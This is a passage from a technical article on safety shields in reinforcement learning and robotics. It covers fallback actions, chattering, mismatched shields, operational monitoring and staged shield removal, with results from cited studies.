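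The researchers then kept the number of demonstrations at 200 but had 150 of them follow varied paths. With the filter on, success rose to between 65 and 75 per cent, although these demonstrations contained no obstacles to avoid. Demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle raised success to between 75 and 90 per cent. A reinforcement learning agent probably has the same weakness in states it never reached while exploring, and training through the shield is one way to get it to visit those states.

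Adding a shield after training does not always hurt. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied the same learned filter to a strong and a weak policy for handling a bag of sweets. The filter did not override the strong policy unnecessarily, and it made the weak one safer without retraining.

### Stalling and chattering

After training, a policy usually stops exploring, so a single override can trap it. Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of ten cells and the shield blocks the step out of the last one. If the fallback is to stop, the robot tries the same step forever, and the shield overrides 100 per cent of its actions. If the fallback is to step back one cell, the robot walks forward and is blocked again, so the override rate is 50 per cent. If the fallback returns it to the first cell, it repeats the whole corridor, and the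 rate is 10 per cent. The robot makes equally little progress in all three cases, despite the different override rates.

With continuous actions, the same conflict appears as chattering, a rapid oscillation at the safety limit. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace it to filters that look only at the next correction. Such a filter lets a drone fly close to the limit and then pushes it back hard. The controller's next proposal is safe, so it goes through, and the drone heads for the limit again. Their filter minimises the corrections over the next $M$ steps together:

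$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert a_j - e_j\rVert^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the action the controller would propose $j$ steps ahead, $e_j$ is the action the filter would execute, and the weights $w_j$ shrink with $j$. The filter predicts the proposals by simulating the controller, so this version does not work for a human pilot.

They tested it on a real Crazyflie drone with a conventional controller, not a learned policy. The controller was set to fly the drone 1.5 metres to either side of its starting point, beyond the 0.75-metre limit. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

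| Measure | One-step filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the oscillation | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Rate of change of the inputs | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Number of corrections | 76 | 194 |

The ten-step filter made more than twice as many corrections, but the drone flew much more smoothly because the filter acted earlier and more gently. The longer horizon raised computing time by about 60 per cent in simulation.

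Chattering can threaten safety as well as performance. The filter's guarantee assumes that its model's error stays within a bound that engineers estimate from test flights. If those flights did not include rapid input changes like these, the real error may exceed the bound.

### Choose the fallback for the task

The fallback is often the easiest part of a finished system to improve. In state B, substituting "cross" for "leap" instead of "retreat" raises the return from 1.8 to 7.2 without any retraining. The value lost at one override is

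$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,e),$$

where $e$ is the fallback action. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ describe the best safe policy, the loss is $8-2=6$ for "retreat" and 0 for "cross". Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define recovery regret as the average of this loss over the states that the agent visits, with zero for every state where the shield doesn't act.

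A better fallback can't undo earlier decisions, such as entering B when the long way round is worth more.

An obvious choice of fallback is the safe action with the highest value in the policy's own table. But a policy trained without a shield has values that ignore later overrides, so this action may lead straight to another blocked one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, correct the values around the agent's position before choosing. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns from steps simulated with a model of the environment. At each step, their shield works as follows:

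1. It checks whether the policy's preferred actions remain safe over a prediction horizon $N$, where $N=0$ covers only the next move. If they do, the proposed action runs.
2. Otherwise, the shield copies the Q-values of all states within $N+1$ steps.
3. It updates the copy with simulated steps, replacing any unsafe action as it would in reality.
4. It picks the best action according to the copy, with a small chance of a random one, and checks that action before executing it.

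The original table never changes, so a temporary obstacle leaves no false values behind.

The researchers trained an agent without a shield on two small grids, with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 per step. After training, they added obstacles that blocked the learned route in one grid. In the other, they kept a gate shut until the third step, though it had been open during training. The table shows the number of steps to the goal divided by the fewest possible, averaged over six starting cells per grid.

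| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no shield | never arrives | never arrives |
| Original policy, fallback "stop" | never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Policy retrained in the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Extending the horizon from 0 to 1 was enough to get around the new obstacles. Extending it to 2 shortened the route only slightly, while computing time in that grid rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. Stopping was the best response to the gate only because it opened so soon. If it had stayed shut until step 7 or later, a detour would have been faster. The retrained agent probably did poorly at the gate because it observes only its position, so it can't tell whether the gate is open.

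Both environments are tiny and have no moving obstacles. Jin and colleagues also assume a static environment, a complete model, and a horizon that covers every reachable state when they argue that the shield finds the best route.

Banerjee and colleagues apply a similar idea to continuous actions. Their shield plans five steps ahead and chooses the action sequence with the highest total reward plus the learned value of its final state. It considers only states from which a simple backup policy could still reach safety. They compared it with a shield that always hands control to the backup policy, on eight tasks with moving obstacles. Averaging the per-task results in the paper's table gives 21 interventions per episode for the planning shield and 90 for the simpler one, though the paper's text reports 24.7 and 124.1. In one of the hardest tasks, where the agent passes through openings in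 two rotating walls, the return was 13.0 with planning and −0.9 without. Both agents trained with their shields on, so the gap also reflects what the planning agent learned from better fallbacks. Planning took about 0.4 seconds per intervention and requires an exact model of a deterministic environment.

A policy that can't be retrained may do better with a fallback that keeps it in familiar states. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback that brakes a robot arm, slowing or stopping it along its intended path instead of pushing it aside. In three simulated tasks near a moving object, the arm succeeded in 70 per cent of runs without a safety intervention, 69 to 72 per cent with braking, and only 4 per cent with a control barrier function, which pushed it off its path. A real arm sorting blocks beside a person had a success rate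 of 80 per cent with braking and 43 per cent with the barrier function. Braking works because the person or object eventually moves away. It can't take a robot around an obstacle that stays in its path, as Huang and colleagues point out.

### When the training and deployment shields differ

An engineer may deploy the policy with a different shield from the one used in training, for instance after a new safety review. Even a looser shield can lower the return, as the two-state example shows.

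| Training shield | What the policy proposes | Deployment shield | Return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks "leap" | enter, cross | Also blocks "cross", substitutes "retreat" | 1.8 | 6 |
| Blocks "cross" and "leap", substitutes "retreat" | long | Blocks only "leap" | 6 | 7.2 |
| Blocks "retreat" and "leap", substitutes "cross" | enter, retreat | Blocks only "leap" | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Blocks "leap", substitutes "cross" | enter, leap | Blocks "leap", substitutes "retreat" | 1.8 | 7.2 |

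In the third row, the agent relied on the old shield to replace "retreat" with "cross", but the looser shield lets it retreat. In the last row, both shields block the same action and differ only in their fallback.

There is a simple test for whether a mismatch matters. As with removing a shield, swapping one changes nothing until the first step at which the executed actions differ. An engineer can therefore run the new shield in the background while the old one stays in control, and count the share $p$ of episodes with at least one disagreement. The average return can change by at most

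$$p \times (\text{highest possible return} - \text{lowest possible return}).$$

If returns lie between 0 and 100 and the old and new shields disagree in 2 per cent of episodes, the average return changes by at most 2 points. If they disagree in many episodes, the engineer should test the policy with the new shield in simulation and try a better fallback before retraining. Retraining is necessary if the return is still too low, or if a new safe route is worth learning. Off-policy training can reuse old data on executed actions if the environment itself hasn't changed.

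Some mismatches are deliberate. *Safety Filtering While Training* used a filter that minimised one correction at a time during training and two at a time in testing, because the longer horizon reduced chattering for every agent. The hardware filter also had to allow for a larger model error than the simulation filter. The researchers suggest that this extra caution widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered behaviour, which may be why training through the filter helped more on the real drone. The two experiments can't confirm this explanation because they used different tasks.

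A shield built for another machine may also miss hazards. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested a learned filter on robot bodies absent from its training data. The filter acted on 9.2 per cent of steps and reduced the collision rate from 64.1 to 49.8 per cent. This is a useful improvement but far from a guarantee of safety, and retraining the task policy would not make the filter itself reliable.

If a system rebuilds its shield from new data, every update can create a mismatch between the shield and the policy. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* notes that its guarantee applies to a fixed set of states and does not automatically extend to repeated online updates. Each new shield therefore needs its own safety check and performance test.

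### What to monitor in operation

The log should contain the proposed and executed actions, the size of each correction, and the rate of change of the executed inputs. It should also record task progress and the longest run of consecutive overrides, since the average override rate may not show that a robot is stuck. Comparing the shield's predicted next state with the measured one reveals errors in its model.

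A rising override rate has several possible causes, and the other measurements help to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What else to look for |
|---|---|
| More hazards in the environment | More steps in restricted states, but the same share of them with an override |
| Unfamiliar situations for the policy | An override on a larger share of steps in restricted states |
| A worn motor or a heavier load | Larger errors in the predicted next state |
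| A faulty sensor | Overrides where a second sensor detects no hazard |
| A shield that acts earlier | Smaller corrections and smoother motion after an update |
| A loop at the safety limit | The same few states recurring without task progress |

If the policy is still learning, the rate of shield interventions can rise even as the policy becomes more purposeful. Banerjee and colleagues found that agents with the simple backup policy often triggered it more as training went on, because they explored less and headed more directly for the goal, and obstacles blocked their way.

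To break a loop, the system needs a response other than the same fallback, such as planning a new route or calling an operator. If the cause is a model error or a faulty sensor, the engineer should restrict operation until the shield is reliable again, because retraining the policy would leave the safety problem in place. The engineer should also check any sudden fall in the override rate, since it could mean that a camera has stopped detecting obstacles.

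## Prepare an agent to run without its shield

Some shields can run only in simulation. A shield may need more computing power than the physical machine has, or exact positions that the machine's sensors can't supply. Yang and colleagues give both reasons for training a humanoid robot with a safety filter and then running it without one. In other cases, the shield is stricter than the task requires and reduces the agent's reward.

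Removing the shield also removes the formal guarantee. The shield checked every action before execution, so the guarantee held for any policy, even an untrained one, and doesn't show that the policy is safe without the shield. That requires separate evidence, usually from tests. If the policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, this upper limit is about 0.3 per cent, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test.

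*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This works for a table that lists one permitted action per state, because the table already contains the shield's decisions. But a policy can be optimal behind the shield and still depend on it, as when a network has relied on a mask to rule out blocked actions, or a policy proposes "leap" because the shield turns it into "cross".

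The policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also needed its shield. The researchers ran the policy without the shield after every update, and it was still unsafe on its own at the end of training.

### Switching the shield off, at once or gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues ran the main experiment on removing a shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their preemptive shield tracks every state the agent could be in and blocks an action if, from any of those states, it could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

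The researchers trained agents with REINFORCE, PPO, a discrete version of soft actor-critic, and two forms of deep Q-learning. REINFORCE ran for 5,000 episodes and the step-based methods for 100,000 steps. The shield often made learning much faster because even random exploration could reach the goal. In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, a purely random agent crashes after about 12 steps without the shield but reaches the exit after about 47 steps with it. In Avoid, where patrolling robots guard the way to the goal, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner for a return of about −100, when the best possible was 991. Even with the shield, both forms of deep Q-learning had trouble finding the optimal policy.

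In the removal test, the agent first trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks over 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
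|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation. The agent still earned more reward than one that had never had a shield. With gradual removal, the reward stayed about the same as that of the permanently shielded agent. The count of 27 makes gradual removal look somewhat safer than it was, because the shield was still blocking some actions while $p$ fell. The 5 violations after learning are the better measure.

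A small calculation shows what gradual removal teaches. Suppose that leaping into the gorge earns −20, crossing earns 8, and a post-posed shield replaces "leap" with "cross" with probability $p$. Proposing "leap" is then worth

$$8p - 20(1-p) = 8 - 28(1-p).$$

At $p = 1$ the two actions tie. At $p = 0.9$ "leap" is worth 5.2, as if the designer had set an override penalty of 2.8, but here the reduction comes from real falls. If leaping earned 20, as in the original example, the same schedule would teach the agent to leap. Removing the shield can therefore work only if breaking the rule reduces the agent's reward, as it did in Obstacle and Avoid, where hitting a trap or being caught earned −1,000.

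The calculation doesn't explain why gradual removal caused so few violations. In a table of values, the estimate for "leap" changes only when the agent leaps. If the estimate starts at 20 and the learning rate is 0.1, it takes four falls to drop below 8, whether they come in four visits or in 40. REINFORCE is more fragile because a crash with a large negative return lowers the probability of the good actions in that episode as well as the fatal one. A burst of crashes can therefore undo much of what the agent has learned. Gradual removal may avoid this by mixing a few crashes with many successful episodes, which is a plausible explanation that Carr and colleagues did not test.

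### Why the shield helped here but not in Snake

In the Snake experiments, deep Q-learning agents trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one. This is most likely because the reward was easy to find. A snake comes across apples by moving around, so the shield mostly took away crashes that the snake could have learned from. The reward is harder to find in Evade, where a random agent reaches the exit in about 1 per cent of episodes without the shield and 8 per cent with it. An agent has almost nothing to learn from until it reaches the exit, and it keeps what it has learned when the shield is removed.

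The two tests also differed in whether the agents kept learning after the shield was removed. The Snake researchers switched it off only to test finished policies, while the agents of Carr and colleagues went on learning for up to 4,000 episodes. The Snake agents might have recovered too with more training, so their results show a risk in removing a shield from a finished policy, not in using one early in training.

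### Ending the episode at an override

Wagener, Boots and Cheng take a different approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. The shield stays on throughout training, but the agent never profits from its corrections. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of ending up unsafe after action $a$ if $\mu$ then takes over. The shield intervenes if

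$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > m,$$

that is, if the action adds more than a margin $m$ to the risk of following the backup policy straight away. Where even the backup policy is likely to fail, few actions add much risk, so the rule leaves the agent free to try something else.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent acts until the shield intervenes, and the backup policy then brings the machine to safety.
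2. The program stores the agent's steps up to and including the blocked proposal. It gives that proposal a reward of $-R$ and marks the episode as finished.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on these data.

The agent thus learns in a surrogate MDP where every blocked action ends the episode with a penalty. The agent never receives the fallback's reward, so "leap" is worth $-R$ whether the shield substitutes "cross" or "retreat", and the tie disappears. The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, because negative rewards can make a blocked action look best, as they can in RECREG.

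The method comes with a bound on the policy's safety after removal. Let $U(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ ever becomes unsafe, with later failures counting for less. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the surrogate MDP, then

$$U(\hat\pi) \;\le\; U(\hat\pi \text{ with shield}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{R} \;\le\; \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{m+\sigma}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{R},$$

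where $\bar Q(\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start and $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimates. For the first inequality, recall that removing a shield adds at most the probability of an override. Each override costs at least $R$ in the surrogate MDP, and a policy that avoided them all would lose nothing else. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best therefore triggers an override with probability at most $\varepsilon/R$.

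The bound is weak as a certificate. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100, but the policy has to come within 0.01 of the best return to keep the last term below 1 per cent with $R = 1$. Nobody can check that for a deep network. One of the experiments used a margin of 0.08, which makes the middle term at least 8, although a probability can't exceed 1. The bound explains why the method should work, but it can't replace tests.

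The argument also holds only if the shield permits at least one action in every state. Suppose one route earns 1 but leads to a state where the shield blocks every action, and another is safe but earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of $R = 1$, the first route is worth $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the agent takes it, and without the shield it always fails. If the blocked state is 50 steps away, discounting shrinks the penalty so much that $R$ must exceed 194 to deter the agent. The advantage rule avoids this problem because it always permits the least risky action in a state, which is never riskier than the backup policy.

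Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated robots and ran the final policies without interventions. A point robot earned reward for speeding around a circle that lay partly outside the permitted strip. On this task, SAILR had fewer training violations, safer final policies and higher returns than three methods based on constrained optimization. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, had to keep one part of its body within a set height range. SAILR reduced its training violations by orders of magnitude, with final returns similar to those of constrained policy optimization.

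In the half-cheetah experiments, a shield that predicted only the next step prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. A shield that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own. The researchers suspect that the one-step shield sometimes acted too late, in states where every action was already blocked. Policies trained with it became safe only with a large penalty, which fits that explanation, but a larger penalty also lowered the return with both shields. A perfect safety record in training is therefore poor evidence that an agent will be safe without its shield. A shield that looks further ahead prepares the agent better, though each run with the 16-step planner took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

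### Teaching the policy the shield's corrections

A penalty marks the agent's proposal as wrong, but an override also supplies a better action, which the agent can imitate. Yang and colleagues partly use this in their reward, which has one term for how far the proposal breaks the safety condition and another for how far it is from the filter's correction. Removing the filter still lowered success in their navigation task from 99.0 to 92.7 per cent. They also ran policies trained this way on a real humanoid robot with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to go straight at them, and climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the filter and safety reward stumbled. The paper gives no failure rates for these demonstrations.

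Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train directly on the corrections. Their simulated racing car learns from an expert driver that itself breaks the track limits in about a quarter of episodes. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. One step moves the network's actions towards the expert's.
2. Up to eight steps move them towards the safety filter's corrections, by reducing the squared distance $\lVert \pi(s) - e\rVert^2$, where $e$ is the filtered version of the network's current action. The program recomputes $e$ before every step.

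Under certain conditions, the second kind of update provably brings the network's actions ever closer to the safe region in the training states. The proof covers only those states, and its conditions don't hold in the racing task. Only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the sampled states needed a correction, and each update mostly affected states that needed none. The method still worked well. The table shows results with no filter running.

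| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitate the expert with its filter on | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitate the expert, with a safety penalty at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternate, with corrections fixed during each block | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Alternate, with corrections recomputed | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The second row shows that copying safe actions doesn't produce a safe policy. If the filter limits steering to 10 degrees and the network copies that value with an error of 1 degree in either direction, about half of its actions break the limit. Recomputing the correction helps because it updates the network only when its action exceeds the limit.

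Much of the improvement came from the training data. The car collected data by driving partly under its current policy, and the expert labelled the states it reached. Cao and Borrelli then trained new networks by plain imitation on the final data sets. Networks trained on data from an alternating run had a violation in 3.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 30.6 per cent for those trained on data from a plain run. An engineer should therefore query the shield in the states that the policy reaches by itself. Near-collision states also helped in the multi-robot experiments. The correction loss could supplement a reinforcement learning update, but this study tested only imitation.

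For discrete actions, the counterpart is the loss on low valid mass that Doherty and colleagues added for optical networks.

Learning from the shield can't replace the task reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay in the air. Many policies avoid every intervention, and the fewer mistakes the supervisor objects to, the more useless policies remain. Their remedy starts from an earlier policy $\pi_0$ with some knowledge of the task and maximises

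$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-I_t - \omega\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi(s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $I_t$ is 1 at an intervention and the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from $\pi_0$. They prove that the optimal policy for this objective triggers interventions no more often than $\pi_0$. When the task reward is available, as it usually is with a shield, the simplest safeguard is to keep it in the objective.

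### A procedure for removal

No study has tested a complete procedure for removing a shield, but the results suggest the following one. The steps in which the agent runs without full protection belong in a simulator or in a task where some violations are tolerable.

1. **Check the reward.** If breaking the rule earns more than obeying it, change the reward first.
2. **Prepare the policy with the shield fully on.** Wait until the agent reaches its goal reliably and the return has levelled off. Then add a penalty with an ended episode, or a loss on the corrections, and continue until the agent seldom proposes blocked actions in restricted states.
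3. **Lower $p$ in stages,** for example to 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and let the return settle at each, so that the agent faces one fixed MDP at a time. The first stage is less gentle than it looks. If the program draws anew at every step, $p = 0.99$ leaves at least one step unprotected in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes.
4. **Test at every stage with the shield off and exploration off.** Record the return, the violations and the background override rate, as in the four-cell test, and also the visits to restricted states. If violations rise from one stage to the next, go back to the previous $p$ and train for longer.
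5. **Stop when the policy meets a target set in advance,** on new starting states and with several training seeds. A target of 1 violation in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 clean ones.

Robot researchers sometimes use a much looser stopping rule. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permanently ends interventions once the robot completes a single episode with fewer than ten. This is reasonable because those interventions only guide the robot along a demonstrated path. The same rule would be unsafe for a safety shield, because a policy that crashes in 30 per cent of episodes has a 70 per cent chance of passing any single trial.

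The shield should stay if one violation would be unacceptable, if the engineer can't run enough tests to show that the agent meets the target, or if conditions in operation may differ from those in the tests. It should also stay if removing it has no benefit. Oh and colleagues proved that with a perfect filter, the policy and filter together can already reach the best safe return, so removing the filter can't raise the return without breaking the rule. If computing power is the only obstacle to keeping the shield, a simpler one may fit, such as the closed-form filter that Yang and colleagues used in training.
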